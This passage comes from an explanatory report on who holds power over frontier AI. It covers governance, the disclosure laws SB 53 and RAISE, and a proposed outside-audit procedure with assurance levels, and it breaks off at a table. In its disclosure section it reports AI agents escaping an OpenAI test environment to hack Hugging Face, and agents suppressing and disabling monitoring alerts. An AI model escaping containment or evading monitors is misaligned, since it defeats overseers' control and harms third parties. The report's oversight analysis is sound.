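# Whether outside oversight and transparency rules can redistribute power over frontier AI, and who would pay for independent research

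## What power over frontier AI consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Training such a model, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well, takes more computing hardware than most organisations can afford, so a small number of companies do nearly all of it. Companies that train models at or near this level are called frontier developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the best known. They decide which models to train, when to release them and to whom, and what the public learns about them. Power over frontier AI is the ability to make or block those decisions.

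Legislators, researchers and some developers have proposed ways to give outsiders a part in these decisions without nationalizing the companies. The proposals include laws that require companies to publish information, outside audits, evaluators who work inside a developer, and funding for independent research. They differ a good deal in what they would change, which is hard to see without distinguishing between kinds of power.

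### The developers and the groups around them

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 "notable" models for 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, so five companies account for more than half. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so there are probably fewer companies at the frontier than the list suggests.

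Several other groups have an interest in what these companies do. Investors supply capital. Cloud suppliers, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, own data centres that developers rent. Outside evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities. Regulators write and enforce rules. Academic researchers study the models, mostly from outside, and foundations and governments fund much of the work that the companies do not pay for.

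Some organisations belong to more than one group. Google trains its own models and also sells computing to Anthropic, a competitor. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three resell its models. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). An overseer seeking advice from people in the industry would find few with no financial interest in a developer.

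### Five kinds of power

Power over frontier AI includes power over decisions, information, resources, lawmaking and the research agenda. Separating these is useful because a measure can shift one without changing the others.

Power over decisions is the ability to start a training run, release a model, hold it back or pause. Within a company, it depends on who controls the board and the chief executive. Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because the company had to describe its governance in the prospectus for its share sale. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, four of the seven founders are enough to decide an ordinary question. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four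 of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the arrangement as a way to insulate the company from investors so that it can pursue what it regards as best for humanity.

The trust can elect and remove directors but, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. Even a formal majority on the board may not give it control. On 7 October 2026, before the share sale, one of the trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive had the right to break ties, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post also says that the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic has thus taken some power away from its shareholders without giving any to the public or to a government. Its chief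 executive, Dario Amodei, made clear that the company would decide how fast to train and deploy its models. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised that it would pace both for as long as safety required, and added: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." That may reassure people who fear impatient shareholders, but it offers less to those who think political pressure, in the form of law, should influence the decision.

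Power over information is the ability to determine what others know about a model and the company that develops it. By Stanford HAI's count, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and made it open source for only 4. The most common form of release, used for 45 models, was an API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Outsiders can then study the model's answers, but not its inner workings, for as long as the developer keeps the API open. Disclosure has also declined. According to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford report, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they publish, fell from 58 to 40. Anthropic's prospectus, with 88 risk factors over 93 pages, is a partial exception. The company published it because securities law protects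 investors, and most of it concerns what an investor would want to know.

Power over resources means control of capital, staff and compute (the hardware and computing time needed to train, run or test models). According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected the full-year total to reach $720–740 billion. Not all of this pays for frontier AI, since the same companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers.

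Anthropic illustrates the scale for a single developer. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. By November its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, and the share sale raised another $81.3 billion. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which is roughly eleven years of revenue at the November rate. The founders' votes protect Anthropic from its shareholders, but it still needs large revenue to meet these commitments, and a long pause in releases would be expensive regardless of who sat on the board.

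Power over lawmaking is harder to measure. Developers influence laws most obviously by lobbying, but their expertise may matter as much, because a legislature that wants to limit a dangerous capability must first learn what models can do, and the developers know most about that. Companies can also gain power when governments depend on them. In an opinion article for the Indian Express, the researchers Sharma and Monalisa argue that governments increasingly exercise authority through systems that private companies build, and so lose some independence without any formal transfer of power. Their main example is Palantir, which sells software to defence, intelligence, immigration and police agencies. Palantir is not a frontier developer, so the argument applies to frontier developers only to the extent that governments come to rely on their models in a similar way.

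### The research agenda and the move from universities to companies

Power over the research agenda is the ability to influence which questions scientists study and which methods they use. Universities once had much more of it. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the change, and Thompson told MIT Sloan that universities were being priced out of the field.

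Their figures cover both the inputs to AI research and its outputs. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. In 2021, industry's models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones. Companies produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, by which time universities had largely stopped building leading systems. Universities continued to publish, and the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose much more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

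The most recent comparable numbers show the same pattern. Companies produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models Stanford counted for 2025, universities produced one on their own, and five came from collaborations between the two. The difference from the *Science* paper's 96% isn't evidence of a decline, because that paper counted the largest models and Stanford counts notable ones.

There is some evidence that dominance in building models brings influence over what everyone else studies. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) draws on a finding that research articles with company involvement receive about twice as many citations as those without. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, since well-funded work may simply be better or more useful. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson pointed to work showing that company researchers specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing, at the expense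 of other methods and of research on the social and ethical implications of AI. They wanted enough capability outside the companies to audit and monitor industry's models, or to build alternatives in the public interest, but did not conclude that universities should have a fixed share of the field. An academic who cannot run or inspect a frontier model is in a poor position to check a company's claims about it.

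### Why concentration worries people, and what may be said for it

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns of the usual economic harms of monopoly and monopsony (the buyer's counterpart of monopoly): weak competition, higher costs to consumers, and less rivalry in research. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, similarly fears that a few companies could capture the gains from AI while smaller businesses and their workers lose out. Asianet Newsable reported his remarks alongside those of Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute. Ghosh objects to circular funding, in which the same companies finance, supply and buy from one another, making it difficult to distinguish real demand from money circulating among them. Anthropic's suppliers fit that description fairly well.

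Another worry, about democracy, would remain even if the market were perfectly competitive. Sharma and Monalisa start from the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. They ask why AI companies should decide how fast to go if they believe their own systems could have consequences for civilisation. Voters can remove a government but have no comparable means of removing the people who decide whether to release a model, and they often learn that something is wrong only when an employee speaks up.

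Another worry is that when very few people control a very capable system, their mistakes or bad intentions could cause a catastrophe. Error is the more mundane risk. The first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, including taking harmful actions that nobody directed, and may do so again. Deliberate misuse ranges from ordinary crime to a small group using AI to seize power.

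These worries do not all have the same remedy. More competitors would reduce market power but might make catastrophe more likely, since each company would have more rivals to stay ahead of. Sharma and Monalisa relate Coxon's account that a company can see the danger of moving too quickly and still refuse to slow down because a competitor will not.

One argument for concentration is that a regulator can watch five companies closely more easily than five hundred, and five can more easily agree to slow down together. Another is that concentration makes models easier to secure. A trained model is a set of files that a thief could copy, so every additional organisation that holds a frontier model is another place from which it might leak, and a large company can afford better defences than a small laboratory. Concentrated investment has also benefited outsiders, since much academic work relies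 on software tools that Google and Meta developed and gave away.

The argument has merit, but most of it is conditional. Having few companies to supervise helps only if someone supervises them and has the authority to act. It also makes each company harder to replace, and a government that relies on one of three suppliers may hesitate to shut it down. The chip industry is an extreme example of this trade-off. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so governments can monitor production in one place, but a failure there would disrupt the whole industry. If concentration persists, whether for good reasons or simply because of the costs, the quality of outside oversight matters more.

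### What would count as redistribution

Redistribution of power is a lasting change in who can make or block decisions about what developers train, release, withhold and disclose. Informing more people about those decisions does not in itself redistribute power, because someone may know a great deal about a release and have no say in it. Information can still lead to redistribution, for instance when a legislature acts on it. A developer that gives outsiders a say but can withdraw it next year has not redistributed power, because it still controls whether they have one.

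Four questions help to show what a given measure does:

1. Who learns something that they did not know before?
2. Who may act on it?
3. Can the developer refuse the arrangement, or end it?
4. Who chooses the overseer, and who pays?

Suppose a developer invites four university researchers to test a new model for a month before its release, pays them, and has them sign a confidentiality agreement. They find that the model will help a user write malicious software if the request is indirect enough. They tell the developer, which fixes the worst of the problem and releases the model on schedule. The testing makes the model safer but doesn't shift any power away from the developer. Only the developer could act on the findings, and it was free not to invite the researchers and need not invite them again.

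Suppose the agreement had allowed the researchers to publish. Customers and legislators would then learn of the flaw, which might put some pressure on the developer, but the developer would still decide alone whether to release the model. Now suppose a law requires the test and lets a regulator delay the release until the developer fixes the flaw. Some power has then moved to the regulator, because the developer cannot opt out. The shift may be smaller than it appears if the developer still selects and pays the researchers, because the regulator relies on their reports and the developer can avoid choosing strict researchers next time. Letting the regulator select the researchers, and paying them from a charge on all developers, would solve this problem if the regulator could find four people who understood the model and did not hope to work for its developer.

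## Disclosure requirements and what outsiders can do with the information

A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority. Among the measures proposed for frontier AI, it interferes least with developers, who still decide what to train and release. Supporters expect it to influence those decisions indirectly, by giving outsiders information they can act on. California has had such a law in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, so there is now a little evidence about whether this happens.

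### The theory of disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examine disclosure rules in areas such as food safety, finance and pollution. They describe the working of such a rule as a cycle:

1. A rule compels an organisation to publish information.
2. The people who could use the information notice it and understand it.
3. They act differently because of it, for example by buying elsewhere.
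4. The organisation notices their response and changes its own conduct.

One of their successful cases is the letter grade for hygiene that restaurants in Los Angeles County post. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, understand it without training, and can usually find another restaurant nearby. The owner can tell that a poor grade is driving customers away and knows how to get a better one.

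The cycle can fail at any step. People may never see the information or find it too technical. They may understand it but have no alternative supplier. The organisation may not notice their response, or it may improve the published figure without improving what it measures. Fung, Graham and Weil conclude that disclosure works best when the information fits easily into decisions that people already make.

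Frontier AI fits the restaurant model poorly. Diners who ignore a bad grade risk their own health, whereas a catastrophe involving an AI model could harm many people who never chose to use it. A customer comparing two models cares about price and quality and has little reason to read a long document about biological weapons. The readers who matter are more likely to be legislators, regulators, courts, journalists and rival developers. They have more expertise than the average diner, but most cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

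Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford are more sceptical. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), their article on algorithmic accountability, they dispute the assumption that being able to see inside a system means being able to govern it. They argue that a company can bury the important facts among unimportant ones, that a system may be too complex for even its designers to explain, and that it may have changed by the time anyone has studied it. Their most relevant objection here is that disclosure achieves little, and may leave the public more cynical, if the people who receive the information have no power to make the organisation change.

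Fung, Graham and Weil could accept much of this, since their cycle also stops when readers have no way to respond. For frontier AI, the disagreement is about whether the officials and courts that read a developer's disclosures have, or can obtain, the authority to act on them.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to produce four kinds of document.

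| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public | Yearly review; any material change within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of risk assessments for models in internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
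| Report of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control.

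The framework has to explain how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would consider a model's abilities dangerous, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of the model's files against theft. The law sets no standard for any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), describes the approach as "very light-touch", with developers explaining whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it uses none.

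Once a large developer has published a framework, it has to follow it. It can face a civil penalty for breaking the framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or making a materially false statement about compliance. The duty to follow the framework is probably the strongest part of the law because it makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

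The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic takes in that much about every six and a half minutes at its November 2026 rate of revenue, so a developer of that size would worry more about the publicity than the fine.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also moved risk assessments of internally used models from public documents to confidential summaries, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Others, including the California Chamber of Commerce,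 opposed it unless amended. This is a fairly clear example of industry influence over lawmaking, since the companies' allies helped decide what the companies would have to disclose.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law closely. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two laws have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports, and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The wording differs a little. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026), which might make it harder to satisfy the law with generalities.

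New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with California's 15 days. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Act also gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, so that office can add detail without waiting for the legislature. California removed a provision from its own bill that would have let the state's attorney general use regulations to adjust which developers the law covers.

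A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid a "required share" and has a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew every two years, according to New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). In principle, losing the right to operate in the state is a greater threat than the fines, which legislators reduced much as California's did. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the version passed in June 2025 to $1 million and $3 million in the final law, as Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reports.

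### Protection for employees who report risks

A company chooses what to write in the documents it publishes, so an employee may be the only person who can tell an official that those documents are wrong. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

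An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

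The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem while doing other work may not qualify and may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Contractors lost their protection when legislators narrowed the bill. To be protected, an employee must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the relevant authority. The list does not include journalists, so the protection would not cover a general public warning like the one Jacob Coxon gave after leaving Anthropic.

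The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) seems to offer whistleblowers less, since none of its section headings refers to them.

### What developers have published so far

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model in four risk categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three in each. The tier determines which safeguards the company will apply. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

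The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that had caused OpenAI the most trouble that summer.

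No court has tested this allegation yet, but it shows what a disclosure law can do even with weak standards. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit with no access to OpenAI, could compare two public documents, identify a specific promise that the company appeared to have broken, and explain why that might be illegal. Before SB 53, it could only have accused OpenAI of inconsistency. It still cannot bring a case itself, because only the attorney general can.

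Outsiders know far less about incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law, along with the summaries on internal use and the reports from covered employees. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The report might show whether incidents are becoming more common, but probably not which companies are having them.

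### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks, so the index covers more companies than those at the frontier. It has 100 indicators, each covering a particular fact, and a developer gets a point for each fact it discloses.

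*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* for 2023 found that ten developers were much more open about what their models could do than about how they had made them. On average, the developers received 62% of the available points for capabilities, 20% for data, and 17% each for labour and compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 received full marks for capabilities and 20% for data. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 80% for capabilities and nothing for data or compute. Developers get credit for capabilities by evaluating and describing what a model can do, which is also useful in selling it.

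For the latest edition, the researchers designed new indicators, had outside reviewers check them, and asked 23 companies to take part. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports on six more. Companies could respond to their initial scores before the researchers settled the final ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) acknowledges that most changes at this stage followed directly from what the companies told the researchers. A company can therefore raise its score by engaging with the researchers, but it has to disclose something to earn the points.

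The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Meta's score rose from 54 to 60 and then fell to 31. OpenAI's went from 48 to 49 to 35, and Anthropic's from 36 to 51 to 46. The indicators and the group of companies both changed, so the fall in the average does not prove that the same firms became that much more secretive. But the 2024 improvement, which came when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, did not last, so publicity alone seems to be a weak incentive.

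IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, so low scores elsewhere aren't inevitable. But IBM doesn't compete at the frontier, so its score is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic could publish without helping a rival. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is safe or that outsiders have any influence over it.

### Whether disclosure gives outsiders leverage

The strongest argument for disclosure is that it gives legislators, courts, journalists and rival companies new leverage. The best test of this so far is the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and other software.

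In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an isolated OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, although California's SB 53 did not require it to. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites reporting by Politico.

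The law's definitions help explain the gap. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The only other definition that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A serious break-in at another company can fail to meet any of these conditions.

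OpenAI later published a technical report and an independent report it had commissioned. On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company and used its own publications against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta argues that the company's safety assurances were deceptive. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

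If he wins such an order, a court will have some binding say over how OpenAI tests its models. That would redistribute power, at least while the order lasts, and public information would have contributed to it. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The allegations are untested in court.

The case also shows how much disclosure depends on other powers. The suit rests on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, and both would have been available without SB 53. The suit claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that this claim comes from what the company admitted to Bonta's office. Bonta had opened an investigation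 and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information.

Even the subpoena got the state only limited information, according to its complaint. A passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* describes OpenAI's response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies obstructing the inquiry and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other, might produce a fuller account. Myrow warned that this might not happen if the parties settle before trial.

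OpenAI published more than the law required, and the state quoted some of that material in a lawsuit. Another developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to publish less. This seems a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, so that companies cannot legally respond to that risk by withholding information. It is also an argument for defining incidents broadly enough to include the important ones.

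The attack gave legislators a concrete reason to revise the law, and OpenAI asked them to do so. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a statement in which the company proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but might not cover agents that take over the developer's own computers, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security. A company that knows the most about an incident has an advantage in proposing how the law should define one.

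There is less evidence about rivals and journalists. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, but the timing does not show that the announcement prompted them to. Reuters reports that companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. Those researchers supplied information the companies had not volunteered, rather than using information the companies had disclosed.

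### Wording and confidentiality

Critics of disclosure laws object that the companies write the documents themselves. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own risk categories, thresholds and safeguards, then reports on whether it met them. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Violations are easy to spot when a promise is precise, as with OpenAI's three tiers, but a promise to take "appropriate measures" would be almost impossible to break.

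The ban on materially false statements helps only a little, because it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A summary can also mislead without containing anything false. For example, it might describe five tests a model passed and mention briefly that a sixth was inconclusive. A reader who cannot see the results would not know that the sixth mattered most. Standard questions, like those in the transparency index, would make omissions easier to notice and companies easier to compare. But the questions would become outdated quickly, and developers would learn to tailor their disclosures to them.

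Confidentiality is a harder objection to answer, because some of the information outsiders most want would be harmful or unfair to publish. A detailed account of how a model evaded its safeguards might help someone defeat them deliberately, and a description of a security weakness might help someone steal the model's files. The California legislature gave similar reasons for keeping incident reports from the public, saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

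Trade secrets are another reason. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues in its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset it lacked, it would almost certainly acquire it. xAI also claims that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its property and compelling its speech. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj observes that companies could use the same arguments against later transparency laws. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted the disclosures the law requires. Their compliance weakens the claim that publishing any summary would be ruinous, though it doesn't show that a more detailed one would be harmless.

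SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later. But the developer decides what counts as a secret, and the public cannot tell whether a redaction is justified. Someone outside the company would have to read the original to check, which is one of the main reasons for wanting audits.

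## How an outside audit of a developer works

In an outside audit, auditors use non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. They could check the developer's redactions and also look for problems the developer never wrote down.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for outside audits of AI developers that borrows from financial auditing, aviation safety and security testing. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical difficulties but may also benefit if audits become common. According to the paper, nobody was yet carrying out full frontier audits at the end of 2025, although a few assessments had reached the lowest of its proposed levels.

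### From scope to expiry

Suppose a developer has promised, in the framework it publishes under SB 53, not to release a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack unless safeguards block that use. The developer is about to release a new model, claims to have kept its promise, and hires an auditor to check.

The two sides first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An auditor checking the promise about cyberattacks could miss important risks by examining only misuse, the one area that seems relevant. For example, the developer might give its own staff a version with fewer safeguards, or a thief might copy the model's files and run them with none. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", meaning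 that the auditor is right about one part of the company but wrong about the risk from the whole. They would have auditors examine all of a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and let them widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

The auditor also needs a standard, which can come from law, industry practice or the company's own policies. No generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for a frontier audit. SB 53 sets no standard of its own, so a developer that promised little could easily pass an audit against it. Brundage and colleagues try to limit this problem by letting auditors choose their own measures and decide what counts as a failure.

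The auditor then needs access to the model. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access includes the calculations inside the model and its weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. "Grey-box" access falls between the two. The auditor in the example would also want a version of the model without safeguards, to find out how much damage it could do if the safeguards failed, as well as the developer's internal risk assessments and records of the decision to release the model.

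Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. They can have auditors work on company premises or on monitored laptops, or give them a secure computing environment where they can run tests without copying anything. Ideally, this environment would also prevent the developer from watching the tests, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models not in commercial use.

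The auditor can then repeat some of the developer's own tests to see whether the results hold up, run new ones, and try to get past the safeguards as a criminal would. It should confirm that the model it tests is the one customers will use. It can also interview staff who worked on the release to learn how the company reached its decision, since the company may not have followed its written procedure. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors record their questions and criteria before they see any results, so that they cannot adjust the criteria to suit what they find.

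Before the auditor finalizes its conclusions, the developer sees a draft and can correct factual errors or supply evidence that the auditor missed. This is fair to the developer and makes the report more accurate, but it also gives the developer a chance to argue for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping a record of the developer's objections and the auditor's replies, and sending unresolved disputes to an arbitrator.

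The final report gives the audit's scope and the auditor's conclusions, level of confidence, reasoning, reservations and recommendations. If the developer has refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do. The board and senior executives receive the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public receives a summary but cannot see the evidence behind it. The auditor, who has seen that evidence and doesn't work for the company, states that the summary is fair.

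An auditor's conclusion about an AI company can go out of date in days or weeks, because the developer may connect the model to new tools, relax a filter or train a successor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to specify the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the model's version and safety settings, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, repeat the review after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

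### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who questions a model for three weeks can be much less confident in their findings than one who has spent two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference explicit. The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor assumes about the company |
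|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with limited internal information | Its statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Grey-box access to one or more systems, internal records, interviews across departments | It may be careless, but is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | It may conceal things, but has not compromised the monitoring |
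| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access, short-notice inspections and physical checks of hardware | It will cheat if it can |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The report wouldn't rule out that a more skilled tester could have got such help, or that the company had a more dangerous model it didn't mention. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat the company's tests and check whether it had followed its release procedure. This should reveal sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but probably not determined deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

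They do not think anyone can carry out AAL-3 or AAL-4 audits yet. The main obstacle is completeness, because an auditor at these levels has to establish that the company's information is accurate and that it leaves out nothing important. One way to look for a secret training run is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its chips and checking that the total matches the work it has declared. This is technically difficult, and it would miss important acts that use little computing power, such as an employee disabling a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

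Auditors would also need automated tools to follow changes as they happen, and they would need to agree on which changes are big enough to invalidate an earlier conclusion. This deep access would make a leak more likely. Brundage and colleagues suggest, with considerable uncertainty, that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They intend AAL-4 for demanding uses, such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

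Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company as large as Anthropic, the price is probably a smaller obstacle than the demands on senior staff's time and the risk of a leak. A smaller developer might find even AAL-1 expensive.

### Three assessments from 2026

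METR's work in 2026 includes three assessments that follow parts of this procedure. It tested the internal models of four developers, reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, and investigated the attack on Hugging Face with help from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Reviews of Anthropic's reports | Hugging Face investigation |
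|---|---|---|---|
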